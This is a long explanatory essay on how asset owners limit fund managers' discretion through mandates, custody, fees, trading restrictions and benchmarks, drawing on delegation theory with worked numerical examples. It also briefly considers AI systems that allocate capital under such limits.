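# Investment mandates and guidelines: how asset owners limit the discretion of fund managers and AI capital allocators

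## What an investment mandate is and what it is meant to do

An investment mandate is the set of terms on which a manager invests an asset owner's money. It sets an objective, a benchmark for judging the result, limits on what the manager may do, and a duty to report. The owner may be a pension fund, a sovereign wealth fund, an insurer, a university endowment or a private person, and the manager is the firm or person the owner hires to choose the investments. Church endowments have mandates, and so does the Government Pension Fund Global, in which Norway saves its oil revenue and which is one of the largest pools of money in the world. *Norway wealth fund assets reach $2.6T in H1 of 2026* (Ergocun, 2026) put the fund's capital at 22.68 trillion kroner ($2.38 trillion) at the end of June. Owners of any size use a mandate to hand over decisions they cannot make well themselves, while ensuring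 that those decisions are meant to serve their own purposes.

### The parties and their documents

The owner first writes an investment policy statement (IPS), which sets out what the money is for, how much risk the owner can bear, which kinds of asset it permits, and who decides what. According to *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Institutional Investors* (2010), by CFA Institute, the investment profession's global association, a policy written in calm times can help a board stay on course when markets fall and it is tempted to sell. The Episcopal Church in Hawai`i's *Statement of Investment Objectives and Policy Guidelines* (2022) is meant to reduce surprises over a market cycle, give the manager guidance and limits, and provide a fair basis for judging the manager afterwards.

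The contract between the asset owner and the manager is a separate document, the investment management agreement. Its main text covers powers, fees, liability and termination, and a schedule at the back lists the guidelines, each a single rule such as a cap on any one issuer. The Investment Association's *Model Discretionary Investment Management Agreement* (2021), a template from the trade body of British fund managers, gives the manager full authority to deal within the guidelines "without prior reference to the Client". The Kentucky Public Employees' Deferred Compensation Authority's *Investment Management Agreement (Stable Value)* (2026), a draft contract for managing part of public employees' retirement savings, likewise lets the manager make investment decisions without anyone's approval, provided it keeps to the objectives and guidelines in Exhibit B.

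Parts of the owner's policy are carried into the manager's guidelines. In one of CFA Institute's sample clauses, the owner's investment committee chooses a benchmark for each asset class. Each manager's agreement then includes the relevant benchmark and, except for cash, an expected return at least 0.35 percent above it after fees. This transfer is not automatic. NAPF (2015), then the association of British pension funds, pointed out that the law requires a pension manager to invest with a view to giving effect to the trustees' statement of principles, but managers may resist a contractual duty to comply with it because the trustees can rewrite it on their own. An owner that revises its policy but not the guidelines may therefore change very little for the manager.

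A third party, the custodian, holds the assets. Kentucky's manager may never take possession of the securities or register them in its own name, and every trade settles through the custodian. Under the British template the custodian also keeps the official books. This removes an easy opportunity for theft and gives the owner an independent record of the holdings for checking the manager's work.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has a public mandate, with parliament as an extra layer above the ministry that issues it. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investing with a mandate*, parliament made the Ministry of Finance responsible for the fund by law. The ministry delegated management to the central bank, whose investment arm is Norges Bank Investment Management, and issued a mandate covering what the fund may buy, how much risk is acceptable and how the ministry expects the bank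 to behave. Major changes of strategy go before parliament.

### Separate accounts and pooled funds

An asset owner that wants its own guidelines generally needs a separate account, which holds only its assets under an agreement it has negotiated. A pooled fund combines many investors' money in one portfolio. The fund appoints the manager on behalf of them all, NAPF explained, and each investor usually joins on standard terms. An investor can accept the prospectus or invest elsewhere, but it cannot have a particular company excluded from the portfolio.

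That difference determines where an owner's own rules have any effect. The City of Alexandria (2024), in Virginia, applies the general guidelines for managers in its pension policy only to asset classes that it could hold through an individual account. In other asset classes, an investor exercises control mainly by choosing the fund.

The two forms can also be combined. Kentucky's manager may put money from the separate account into a collective trust, even one run by its own affiliate, if the board agrees beforehand. The trust's own document, including any later amendments, then governs that money. Exhibit B still bears on whether the manager may invest in the trust, but someone other than the board can change the rules for the money held there.

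NAPF described negotiating separate accounts as labour-intensive. It warned that trustees lose bargaining power once they have picked a manager, so they should compare draft contracts while several candidates are still in the running. It also found that managers mostly preferred their own contracts, which often favoured the manager, to the industry's standard form.

### The basic terms in one small example

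Suppose an owner gives a manager $100 million and a benchmark of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. The benchmark is the index or reference portfolio the owner uses to measure the manager's return and risk. If shares return 10 percent this year and bonds 2 percent, the benchmark returns 6.8 percent.

The manager likes shares and puts 65 percent of the money in them. Its active weight (the weight in the portfolio minus the weight in the benchmark) is plus 5 percentage points in shares and minus 5 in bonds. The portfolio returns 7.2 percent, 0.4 percentage points more than the benchmark.

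Tracking error measures how much the gap between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's return varies. It is the standard deviation of that gap, usually stated per year. With a tracking error of 1 percentage point and an average gap near zero, the portfolio should finish within 1 point of the benchmark in about two years out of three. Norway's ministry sets the limit at 1.25 points, which means, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Risk management* page, a gap of more than 1.25 points in only one year out of three. The estimate comes from a model fitted to past prices, and the managers warn that no single measure captures all the fund's risks. A portfolio with a low tracking error can still lose a lot of money. If shares fall by 30 percent and bonds stay flat, a manager who copied the 60/40 benchmark exactly has lost 18 percent of the owner's money with a tracking error of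 zero.

The information ratio is the average return above the benchmark divided by the tracking error. A manager who beats the benchmark by 0.5 points a year on average, with a tracking error of 1 point, has an information ratio of 0.5.

In economic theory, a delegation set is the set of actions that a principal (here the owner) permits an agent (the manager) to choose from. If the guidelines allow anything from 50 to 70 percent in shares, with the rest in bonds, the set includes a portfolio with 65 percent in shares but not one with 75 percent. A real mandate imposes many restrictions at once, and its delegation set contains only the actions that satisfy all of them.

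Norway's sovereign wealth fund gives its manager a narrow set of choices. Norges Bank Investment Management estimates that the benchmark accounts for around 99 percent of the historical variation in the fund's total return. The Ministry of Finance bears the risk that the benchmark is badly designed, and Norges Bank bears the risk of departing from it. Nearly all of the variation in the fund's return therefore comes from the owner's choice of benchmark.

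### Why the owner cannot simply give orders

Owners hire managers for their knowledge. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025), the owner delegates so that somebody close to the markets makes the operational decisions. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Portfolio Delegation and the Effects of Benchmarks* (2020), written by staff of the fund, sets out a standard economic model of this. Before trading, the manager sees a signal that the owner does not see, equal to the coming return plus some noise. If the noise varies as much as the return does, the manager's best estimate of the return is halfway between the signal and what everyone expected. For example, if everyone expected 5 percent and the signal is 9 percent, the manager now expects 7 percent and has a reason to buy more.

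The owner sees only the larger holding, which would look the same if the manager had tossed a coin. If the owner dictated the trades, it would waste the information it is paying for, but if it leaves the manager free, it has to rely on someone whose interests differ from its own. This is the agency problem, and Stracca's *Delegated portfolio management* surveys the economic theory built on it.

The manager may shirk, because research takes time and effort, and a manager who skips it can hold something close to the benchmark and still collect the fee. The manager may also take the wrong risks. If its pay depends only on how its return compares with the benchmark's, copying the benchmark is safe for the manager even when the benchmark is risky for the owner.

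The manager's own business interests can also influence its trades. The British template permits the manager, subject to the guidelines, to put the client's money into funds that it or its affiliates run, and to trade through affiliates where the law allows. Each practice gives the manager a second reason to trade, though neither is improper. FCLTGlobal's *Institutional Investment Mandates* (2022) cites a 2019 survey by State Street, a custodian bank, of nearly a thousand investment professionals, in which 77 percent of owners and 57 percent of managers worried that short-term incentives did not fit long-term objectives. The survey measured concern rather than harm, and FCLTGlobal exists to promote long-term investing, but it is still significant that more than half of the managers shared the concern.

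A few years of results are weak evidence of a manager's skill. Suppose a manager has an information ratio of 0.5, which is good, and that the yearly differences between its return and the benchmark's are independent and follow a bell curve. This manager will still trail the benchmark in about 31 years out of 100, compared with 50 for a manager with no skill, before fees. The good manager has a 33 percent chance of beating the benchmark three years in a row, and the unskilled one has a 12.5 percent chance. An owner who initially thought it equally likely to have hired either one should therefore still see a greater than one in four chance, after three good years, that its manager is unskilled.

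Norway's fund shows how hard it is to judge active management, even with decades of data. The fund returned 15.1 percent in 2025 but finished 0.28 percentage points behind its benchmark, its third year in a row below it, according to Portfolio.hu's *Degeszre kereste magát a norvégok állami vagyonalapja, egyre többen aggódnak miatta* (2026). Yet in a white paper the same year, the ministry estimated that the fund would be 400 to 600 billion kroner smaller without active management, though it conceded that the real estate portfolio had done poorly, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* (2026). Active management can have added value overall even though the fund has recently trailed its benchmark. IPE, a pensions magazine, reported that the government has also asked a new expert council to look at active management.

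### Pay, limits and monitoring

To address these problems, the owner can tie the manager's pay to results, limit what the manager may do, and monitor what the manager does. Each part of a mandate uses one or more of these methods.

| Part of the mandate | Instrument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fee schedule | Pay | A percentage of assets, a performance fee, or both |
| Permitted assets, caps, tracking-error limit | Limits | Norway's 1.25 points |
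| Custody | Limits and monitoring | The manager never holds the assets; the custodian keeps the books |
| Valuations and reviews | Monitoring | Kentucky Public Employees' Deferred Compensation Authority: a daily valuation and a review at least every quarter |
| Notice of breaches | Monitoring | The Investment Association: the manager tells the client as soon as reasonably practicable |
| Termination | Pay | Kentucky's board can end the contract, and the fees, on 30 days' notice |
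| Benchmark | All three | It can set the performance fee, anchor the tracking-error limit and frame the report |

Fees, limits and monitoring are each insufficient on their own. On the $100 million account, an assumed fee of 0.3 percent of assets pays the manager $300,000 a year. If the manager works hard and earns an extra 1 percent, the owner gains $1 million and the manager's fee rises by only $3,000. A performance fee strengthens the incentive but creates other problems, which the theory of pay and limits covers formally. Limits can keep a bad year from becoming ruinous, but a manager can stay within them and do nothing. The manager may not cross a hard limit, and must report and justify crossing a soft one. An owner who monitors the account can spot a forbidden holding quickly but will detect poor judgement only very slowly.

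Under the British template, the manager gives no assurance that it will meet the objectives in the guidelines. It must act with the good faith, care and skill of a professional, so a disappointing return is not by itself a breach. The owner's practical remedy is to end the contract, which it can usually do at will. FCLTGlobal prefers terms of three to five years because owners who can leave at any time tend to react to short-term results, which can owe much to luck. The drawback is that an owner may stay longer with a bad manager. FCLTGlobal also concedes that no fee structure or contract term makes up for hiring the wrong manager.

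### Where AI capital allocators come in

An AI capital allocator is an AI system that decides how to invest money, with or without a person approving each decision. A manager might run one inside an ordinary mandate, a pension fund might use one to divide its money among asset classes, and a private saver might give one authority over a brokerage account. Owners face much of the same difficulty with these systems as with human managers. They would use such a system because it can process information that they cannot, so they are poorly placed to check each trade against their own judgement, and three good years prove little about either a person or an AI system. Fees are a less dependable way to influence an AI system's decisions, because they reward the firm that supplies it, and whether the system's choices respond to them depends on how its developers built and instructed it. Owners therefore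 have to rely more on limits and monitoring, and somebody has to settle beforehand which decisions the system may take, with whose money and up to what size.

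## Deciding how much discretion to leave the manager

An owner with no way to reward or penalise a manager can still decide what the manager may do. Economists have studied this case since Bengt Holmström set out the first model of it in 1977. It is a natural starting point for an AI capital allocator, which has a training objective instead of a fee. It is also the simplest case that shows why an owner would restrict an expert hired for knowing more than the owner does.

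### Delegation without pay

*Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) describes the standard delegation problem. The principal cannot pay the agent more for one action than for another. It can only choose which actions to permit, called the delegation set. The agent, which is better informed but has somewhat different aims, then takes the permitted action it likes best.

Suppose the right weight in shares for an owner is somewhere between 50 and 70 percent. The owner thinks every value in that range is equally likely, while the manager knows the exact figure but always wants to hold 4 percentage points more. This excess is the manager's bias. The owner's loss is the square of the gap between the actual weight and the right one.

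Without limits, the manager always sets the weight 4 points too high, and the loss is 16. If the owner ignores the manager and fixes the weight at 60 percent, the loss averages 33.3. A cap at 66 percent does better than either, with an average loss of 11.7. The manager still overshoots by 4 points when the right weight is below 62, but above that it stops at 66, which is the average of the right weights between 62 and 70. A floor would add nothing, because this manager never wants too little in shares.

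| Manager's bias (points) | Best cap | Average loss with the cap | Free hand | Weight fixed at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 3.5 | 4 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 66 | 11.7 | 16 | 33.3 |
| 8 | 62 | 29.9 | 64 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 60 | 33.3 | 100 | 33.3 |

The best cap falls as the manager's bias grows. At a bias of 10 points the manager always wants at least 60 percent, so a cap at 60 leaves it no choice and the owner might as well set the weight itself. Discretion is also worth less when the owner knows more. If the owner knew that the right weight was between 55 and 65 percent, fixing it at 60 would produce an average loss of only 8.3, and discretion would lose all its value at a bias of 5 points. Owners should therefore allow more discretion when the manager knows much more than they do, and less when the manager's aims are further from theirs.

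Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation* (2008) gives conditions under which the best set of permitted actions is an interval, and shows that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Their earlier paper, *Relational Delegation* (2004), found that a simple threshold is best when the agent's bias is constant and small. When the bias changes sharply with the facts, the principal may do better to permit only two actions rather than an interval.

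A gap can also make sense because real managers have to research the right weight, whereas the manager in the example already knew it. Ball and Gao (2024) studied an agent that must acquire its information, and found that the best set of permitted actions may have a cap and a gap below it. The cap restrains the agent's bias once it learns that a high action is called for. The gap removes the middle option that an uninformed agent would take, which makes staying uninformed less attractive. If the best cap already rules out the agent's favourite uninformed choice, no gap is needed and the set is an interval again.

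### Why a larger share of the profit may buy no extra research

Stoughton (1993) and Admati and Pfleiderer (1997) reached the surprising result that giving a manager a larger share of the return may have no effect on how much research the manager does.

To see why, suppose the manager receives a share b of the fund's return. The fund holds a position x in a risky asset, where x = 1 means fully invested, and keeps the rest in cash that earns nothing. The manager has constant absolute risk aversion g, so its dislike of a gamble of a given size does not depend on its wealth. If returns are normally distributed, the manager values a gamble at its average payoff minus half of g times its variance.

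After seeing a signal s, the manager expects a return E[r|s], or E for short, with variance Var. Its share of the fund's position is then worth

b·x·E − ½·g·b²·x²·Var

to it, and the position that makes this as large as possible is

x = E / (g·b·Var).

Suppose the expected return is 4 percent, volatility is 20 percent (so Var is 0.04) and g is 10, with the whole fund counted as one unit of money. The manager chooses x = 1 when b is 0.1 and x = 0.5 when b is 0.2. Doubling the manager's share halves the bet, so the manager's own exposure, b·x, stays at 0.1.

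Raising the manager's share, b, does not raise the reward for research either. Suppose research would reveal whether the expected return is 8 percent or zero, and without it the manager knows only that the two are equally likely. Under the formula, this knowledge is worth about $200,000 to the manager of a $100 million fund when b is 0.1. It is worth the same when b is 0.2, because the manager adjusts the fund to keep the same personal risk. If the research would cost the manager $250,000 in time and staff, the manager will not do it at either share.

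Paying the manager on its return above a benchmark does not increase effort either, because the manager can hold the benchmark and add the same personal bet as before. *Management Compensation and Market Timing under Portfolio Constraints* (Agarwal, Gómez and Priestley, 2012) calls this the irrelevance result: effort depends only on how much the manager dislikes effort, not on the incentive fee or the make-up of the benchmark.

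### How limits make pay work again

The argument depends on the manager's freedom to shrink or enlarge the fund's position. Suppose the owner caps x at 0.5. At an expected return of 4 percent, the manager with a 0.1 share would like to be fully invested but has to stop at half, so its exposure is 0.05. The manager with a 0.2 share would choose x = 0.5 even without the cap, so its exposure is 0.1. With the cap, raising the manager's share therefore raises its exposure.

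| Fee share b | Exposure b·x, no cap | Value of research to the manager, no cap | Exposure b·x, x capped at 0.5 | Value of research to the manager, x capped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | $200,000 | 0.05 | $25,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | $200,000 | 0.10 | $100,000 |

Gómez and Sharma (2006), in *Portfolio delegation under short-selling constraints*, established this effect for managers whose ability to sell short (to sell borrowed assets in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) is limited. A manager under such a limit puts in more effort when its share of the return is larger. The best linear contract therefore gives the manager a larger share than risk-sharing alone would justify, and the difference grows as the limit tightens.

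The right-hand column of the table also shows that, although the cap makes the fee matter, it lowers the value of research at both fee levels, because a manager that cannot act fully on good news has less reason to look for it. The manager stops wanting more than half the fund in the asset, even on the best news, only at a share of 0.4, where research is again worth $200,000. Agarwal and colleagues also found in their model that a constrained manager works less than an unconstrained one. The owner can recover some of that effort by raising the incentive fee or by choosing a benchmark that leaves the manager room to move in both directions, though benchmarks introduce distortions of their own.

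In this example, a simple cap on risk gets no more research out of the manager than complete freedom would, but limiting the manager to certain positions does. Suppose the owner pays a share of 0.1 and permits only x = 0 and x = 2, the second of which requires borrowing. A manager that does the research loses nothing, because it would choose x = 0 on learning that the expected return is zero and x = 2 on learning that it is 8 percent. A manager that skips the research would prefer x = 1, which is now forbidden. Without better information it finds x = 2 too risky, so it stays in cash and earns nothing from its share. Research is now worth about $390,000 to the manager, so it will pay the $250,000 cost.

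This contract again leaves a hole in the middle of the permitted set, and adds a fee. It demands a lot of the owner, who has to know which positions an informed manager would want. But it shows that restrictions can do more than protect an owner from a reckless manager.

### The contract as a menu of strategies

*Portfolio Performance and Agency* (Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter, 2009) derives the best combination of pay and restrictions without assuming a particular form of fee. In its model, the manager dislikes effort, chooses how hard to work, and then sees a private signal about the market. More effort makes the signal more likely to be informative, but the manager cannot tell an informative signal from noise.

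The contract is a menu with one item for each signal the manager might see, consisting of a portfolio strategy and a rule for dividing the proceeds. The manager accepts the contract, does its research, sees the signal and picks an item. The owner has to write the menu so that the manager wants to do the research and then wants to pick the item intended for the signal it saw. The best menu depends on what the owner can observe.

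In what economists call the first best, the owner can observe and dictate both the manager's effort and its use of the signal, and the manager receives a fixed proportion of the portfolio. The manager has no reason to misreport its signal, because it would then receive the same proportion of a worse portfolio.

In the second best, the owner cannot see effort but can make sure that the manager uses the signal as intended, perhaps through close monitoring. A fixed proportion no longer gives the manager enough reason to work. The best fee becomes

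B × [R_P + k × (R_P − R_B)],

where R_P is the return on the managed portfolio, R_B the return on a benchmark that an uninformed investor would hold, and B and k are constants. (Returns here include the original dollar, so a gain of 12 percent counts as 1.12.) The manager gets a proportion of the portfolio plus a bonus for beating the benchmark.

With k at 1, this fee doubles the manager's stake in its own judgement. Suppose the benchmark gains 6 percent and the intended portfolio gains 12. The manager's pot grows by 18 percent, so the portfolio's 6-point lead over the benchmark becomes a 12-point lead for the manager. The doubled stake motivates the research, but it also exposes the manager to more risk than it wants. If it could, the manager would move the portfolio halfway back towards the benchmark. The portfolio would then gain 9 percent and the manager's pot 12, the same as under a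 plain proportional share of the intended portfolio. This would cancel the bonus's effect, so Dybvig and colleagues consider trading restrictions an essential part of the contract.

In the third-best case, the owner can check neither the manager's effort nor the signal. Restricting the manager to the menu is no longer enough, because the manager can pretend to have seen a weaker signal and pick a more cautious item. Dybvig and colleagues connect this with pension plans' worry about closet indexers, managers who charge active fees for something close to the index. Their remedy is to pay the manager extra for acting on extreme signals. Most of the extra money goes to managers who report very good news, since they already expect to be well paid and only a large bonus would influence them.

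One numerical example shows what each loss of visibility costs an owner with 100 to invest. The third column gives the sum the owner would need to be equally happy investing alone, without the manager's information.

| What the owner can observe or control | Manager's effort (0 to 1) | Worth to the owner | Manager's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and use of the signal | 0.69 | 104.2 | 2.15 percent of the portfolio |
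| Use of the signal only | 0.50 | 101.5 | 1.77 percent, plus the benchmark bonus with k = 1 |
| Neither | 0.35 | 100.6 | About 1 percent on average, varying with the signal |

Hiring the manager is worth 4.2 to the owner in the best case and 0.6 in the worst. The size of the drop depends on an invented cost of effort, so it is not an estimate for any real fund. In this example, hiring the manager is worth 1.5 instead of 0.6 if the owner can verify how the manager uses its information, even though the manager's effort remains hidden.

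### What depends on the assumptions

Dybvig and colleagues assume complete markets, meaning that investors can buy a payoff tied to any outcome of security prices. This lets the menu specify a whole pattern of payoffs for each signal. Actual guidelines are simpler, setting ranges for asset classes, caps on single issuers and limits on tracking error. Dybvig and colleagues acknowledge that these are not necessarily the restrictions their model predicts.

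They also give owner and manager the same logarithmic utility, under which a person's willingness to take risk grows in proportion to wealth. The simple formula for the fee depends on this assumption. With other degrees of risk aversion, the best fee is a curve instead of a straight line, although a straight line came close to it in their simulations. The result about understating signals also held when they made the owner somewhat more or less cautious.

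A third assumption, the mixture model, is that effort changes only the odds of getting an informative signal. It guarantees that the benchmark in the fee is the portfolio an uninformed investor would choose. Without it, the manager still receives a bonus relative to some benchmark, but that benchmark may depend on the signal the manager reports. Real mandates use a fixed index, so the model's support for ordinary benchmark fees is fragile.

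The case for restrictions holds more generally. The $100 million example used a different kind of utility and did not need complete markets, but the manager could still cancel the effect of its fee unless the owner limited its trades. Both settings require a manager that can cheaply adjust the fund's risk.

Both also leave out time. A manager that wants to protect its reputation, or expects good results to attract new clients, has reasons to work that are not in the contract. Stracca reviewed models of reputation over several periods as a separate branch of the theory.

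In this model, the manager is tempted to take too little risk given what it knows, and the restrictions are meant to prevent that. Most limits in an ordinary mandate, however, are upper limits. To explain those, we have to consider what else a manager might do with its freedom.

### Which funds restrict their managers

The best-known evidence comes from American mutual funds, which must disclose their investment restrictions to the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Why constrain your mutual fund manager?* (Almazan, Brown and colleagues, 2004) examined funds investing in US shares from 1994 to 2000. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it found that about 70 percent of funds barred short selling and more than 90 percent barred buying on margin (with borrowed money). Many funds did not use the freedom they had. On average, fewer than 1 percent of the funds that could invest in options did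 so, and fewer than 15 percent of those that could invest in futures did.

Almazan and colleagues found restrictions more often in four kinds of fund:

- funds whose boards had a higher proportion of inside directors, who have ties to the management company
- funds with more experienced managers
- funds run by a team instead of one person
- funds outside the large fund groups

Restrictions plausibly replace other forms of discipline. Inside directors may be less willing to challenge the manager. An experienced manager has less of a career left to lose than a young one, and it is harder to blame one person for a team's decision. A large group, by contrast, has more staff to supervise its managers and more jobs with which to reward them. But the pattern is a correlation, and other explanations could fit it.

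Funds with many restrictions and funds with few earned similar risk-adjusted returns. Almazan and colleagues take this as a sign that each fund had chosen the contract that suited it, in which case neither group should outperform the other. But returns would also be similar if the restrictions made no difference.

Studying changes in a single fund's rules is more informative, because it compares the fund with itself. Fulkerson and Hong (2021), in *Investment restrictions and fund performance*, studied such changes from 1996 to 2011, when mutual funds were generally loosening their restrictions. Performance and inflows did not improve, and risk did not change on average. Funds that removed restrictions became more likely to replace their managers, which fits the idea that the threat of dismissal and a written rule are partly substitutes. Jordan (2014), in a working paper with the same title,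 also studied such contract changes and doubted that the restrictions had been binding.

Pension mandates may be different. *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility* (He and Xiong, 2008) cites Jame's (2010) finding that pension funds' trades did significantly better outside the S&P 500 index of large American companies than inside it. Jame estimated that tracking-error constraints reduced the performance of the funds' trades by about 0.3 percentage points a year. On a whole $100 million account that would be $300,000 a year, equal to the annual fee in the earlier example, but the actual cost would depend on how much the account trades. A restriction that costs this much is binding and needs a justification.

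### The argument for a narrow mandate

He and Xiong offer an explanation for why owners confine managers to one market. Suppose an owner hires a manager to invest in American shares. The manager sometimes notices a good opportunity elsewhere, and forbidding it from taking that opportunity seems wasteful. Expertise alone can't explain the prohibition, because a specialist would mostly stay in its own market voluntarily.

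In the model, the manager can work to learn more about its main market, and it also receives weaker information about another market without any work. The owner sees only the fund's return and the main market's return, so it cannot tell whether a good result came from the manager's work or from the information about the other market.

Suppose the main market is equally likely to rise or fall, and a manager predicts its direction correctly 80 percent of the time if it works and 60 percent if it shirks. The manager holds cash when it predicts a fall. The chance that the market and the fund both rise is then 40 percent if the manager works and 30 percent if it shirks, so a bonus for that outcome rewards effort reasonably well.

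Suppose the owner also lets the manager use tips about another market, which are right 70 percent of the time, whenever the news about its own market is bad. The chance that the main market and the fund both rise would go up to 43.5 percent for the hard worker and 37 percent for the shirker. The owner would pay the bonus more often, and effort would raise the chance of earning it by 6.5 percentage points instead of 10. To give the manager the same incentive through this bonus, the owner would have to spend about two-thirds more.

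The cheapest contract for keeping the manager in its own market pays a bonus if the fund rises with the market or holds its value while the market falls. It pays nothing if the fund rises while the market falls, because such a large deviation from the benchmark is evidence that the manager has invested outside that market. In effect, this is a strict tracking-error limit. An owner that wants the manager to look outside that market has to reward a rise in a falling market too, and give a larger bonus for outperformance.

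In He and Xiong's model, the owner cannot write rules about the holdings themselves, because managers can hide them. They mention Nick Leeson of Barings and Jérôme Kerviel of Société Générale, traders who concealed their positions from their own banks for long periods. Dybvig and colleagues assume instead that the owner can verify the portfolio. That assumption fits a separate account with an independent custodian better than it fits a trading desk or an opaque pooled fund, so the owner of a separate account can rely more on direct rules and less on inferences from returns.

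Freedom to invest elsewhere also tempts the manager to gamble. Imagine a strategy that gains 10 percent in nine years out of ten and loses 90 percent in the tenth. Its average return is zero. The manager collects a bonus in each of the nine good years, but its pay cannot fall below zero in the bad one, so the owner bears the loss. Selling insurance against rare events produces returns of this kind. In the model, the manager will pass over a genuine opportunity if the gamble pays off more often than its tips prove right.

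Discouraging gambles with rare large losses is expensive. He and Xiong found that the owner may have to pay the manager something when the fund falls together with its market, so that a manager who didn't gamble loses less in a bad year. Because this payment also rewards failure, the owner has to offer larger bonuses for success. As such gambles become easier to find, fewer managers are worth the cost of a broad mandate.

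This gives a reason for upper limits on deviation. It predicts that mandates should be narrower for managers with less ability and for managers in markets that are hard to analyse. He and Xiong point to hedge funds, which tend to attract talented managers and give them wide freedom. The mutual funds studied by Almazan and colleagues fit the first prediction less well, because their more experienced managers were more restricted. However, experience is a poor measure of ability, so this does not refute the prediction.

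### When the money cannot move

Even a well-designed narrow mandate can cause an owner to miss opportunities. If corporate bonds fall sharply because a large holder has to sell, a share manager may notice that they have become cheap but cannot buy them. The bond managers can, but they are already invested and may have no new money. Only the owner can move money between them, and the owner hired managers because it knew less about markets.

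He and Xiong argue that this helps to explain why capital is often slow to reach distressed markets, even when those markets offer good returns. Each owner may be right to restrict its own managers, but together these restrictions can keep assets mispriced for longer. A 2003 report by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, drew on interviews with more than 100 practitioners in 14 countries. It found that mandates were already becoming narrower, with tighter limits on tracking error and more restrictions on individual securities.

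An asset owner that limits its managers' discretion takes on the decisions they can no longer make. If it confines every manager to one market, it must decide how much to put in each, and it needs the staff and authority to do so when prices move. If its investment committee meets four times a year and cannot act in between, a somewhat broader mandate may be worth the extra agency cost, at least for a manager whose holdings the owner can see.

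## Choosing the benchmark

An owner that confines a manager to one market has to define that market, usually by naming a benchmark. The benchmark also gives the manager a target, and in many contracts the manager's pay depends on beating it. *Is There Too Much Benchmarking in Asset Management?* (Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues, 2023) cites Ma, Tang and Gómez's finding that around 80 percent of American mutual funds explicitly tie portfolio managers' pay to performance against a benchmark. But it also cites Ibert and colleagues, who found that Swedish fund managers' pay responded surprisingly weakly to results.

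### What makes a benchmark usable

A benchmark should be investable, meaning that the owner could have put its money there instead of hiring the manager. If an index includes bonds that hardly ever trade, a manager can trail it without making a mistake. The owner also has to name the benchmark before the period starts, because afterwards anyone can find an index that the portfolio has beaten. Finally, the benchmark has to suit the purpose of the money. An index of large American companies can be investable and named in advance but still be wrong for a manager hired to find small ones.

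| Benchmark | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market index | The S&P 500 | Its weights follow market values, not the owner's needs |
| Custom index | World shares without tobacco companies | The owner must pay someone to calculate it, and may be tempted to tinker |
| Peer group | The median return of similar managers | Nobody can hold it, or know it in advance |
| Liability | The present value of the pensions a fund has promised | No available assets may match it exactly |
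| Reference portfolio | 70 percent world shares and 30 percent government bonds, through index funds | It is too coarse for judging a specialist |

A custom index keeps the benchmark consistent with the owner's prohibitions. Suppose an owner forbids tobacco shares but leaves them in the benchmark, where they make up 1 percent. If they return 30 percent in a year when everything else returns 10 percent, the benchmark returns 10.2 percent. A manager who matches the rest of the benchmark then trails by 0.2 percentage points because of the owner's decision.

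Peer groups are popular even though they fail two of the tests. *Peer versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* found that 71 percent of managers were paid based on their performance relative to peers. Those managers worked harder and earned higher returns before fees, but their firms also collected more in fees, so investors did not necessarily keep the gain. A peer group's median return also rises when the worst performers close and are dropped from the data. If ten managers return 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 percent, the median is 5.5 percent. If the three worst then close and the data provider drops them, the median becomes 7 percent.

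For a pension fund, the liability may be the only benchmark that measures what the owner cares about. Suppose the fund owes pensions worth $100 million today and holds $100 million of bonds. Interest rates then fall by 1 percentage point, which raises the value of the pensions by 15 percent and the bond index by 5 percent. If the manager beats the index by 1 percentage point, an excellent result by that benchmark, the bonds are worth $106 million and the pensions $115 million, so the fund is $9 million short.

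A reference portfolio is a cheap, simple mix of assets that the owner could run with almost no staff. The owner uses it to test whether the whole investment operation, including decisions that no single manager makes, has earned its cost. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, has adopted one.

### Why the manager ignores the risk inside the benchmark

Richard Roll showed in 1992 that a manager who maximises return relative to a benchmark while keeping tracking error low will generally not build an efficient portfolio for the owner, even if the manager is honest and forecasts well. For such a manager, the benchmark is the riskless asset, however much its value swings, because copying it leaves no tracking error. Holding cash is risky because the manager falls behind if the benchmark rises.

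Norges Bank Investment Management's note on delegation sets out the mathematics. An owner investing for itself chooses portfolio weights x to maximise

x′μ − ½·γ·x′Σx,

where μ lists the assets' expected returns, Σ holds their variances and covariances, and γ is the owner's dislike of risk. The first term is the portfolio's expected return and the second is a penalty for its variance. With weights that add up to 1, the best choice is

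x_I = θ + Δμ/γ.

Here θ is the minimum-variance portfolio, the mix with the lowest possible risk. The term Δμ/γ is a set of tilts, adding up to zero, towards assets with high expected returns and away from the others. If the assets are uncorrelated, the tilt in each one is the excess of its expected return over that of θ, divided by γ times its variance.

The manager cares only about its active weights, d = x_M − x_B, where x_B is the benchmark. If it has the same forecasts and the same γ as the owner, it maximises

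d′μ − ½·γ·d′Σd.

The active weights must add up to zero, and the solution is

x_M = x_B + Δμ/γ.

The owner and the manager want identical tilts, but the owner applies them to the safest available mix and the manager applies them to the benchmark. The manager's portfolio therefore differs from the owner's by x_B − θ, and giving both of them better forecasts would not close that gap. The derivation does not depend on the manager being human, so an AI capital allocator that maximised the same objective would choose the same portfolio.

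The note illustrates this with three uncorrelated assets, a γ of 5 and a benchmark of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. The figures are not meant to be realistic. The minimum-variance mix has an expected return of 2.62 percent, so the tilt in shares is (0.05 − 0.0262) / (5 × 0.0225), or 21 percentage points.

| | Expected return | Volatility | Minimum-variance mix | Tilt | Benchmark | Manager holds | Owner wants |
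|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 5% | 15% | 18 | +21 | 60 | 81 | 39 |
| Bonds | 1.5% | 8% | 62 | −35 | 40 | 5 | 27 |
| Real estate | 4% | 14% | 20 | +14 | 0 | 14 | 34 |

The owner wants a third of its money in real estate to spread the risk. The manager buys some real estate but puts more than four-fifths of the portfolio in shares.

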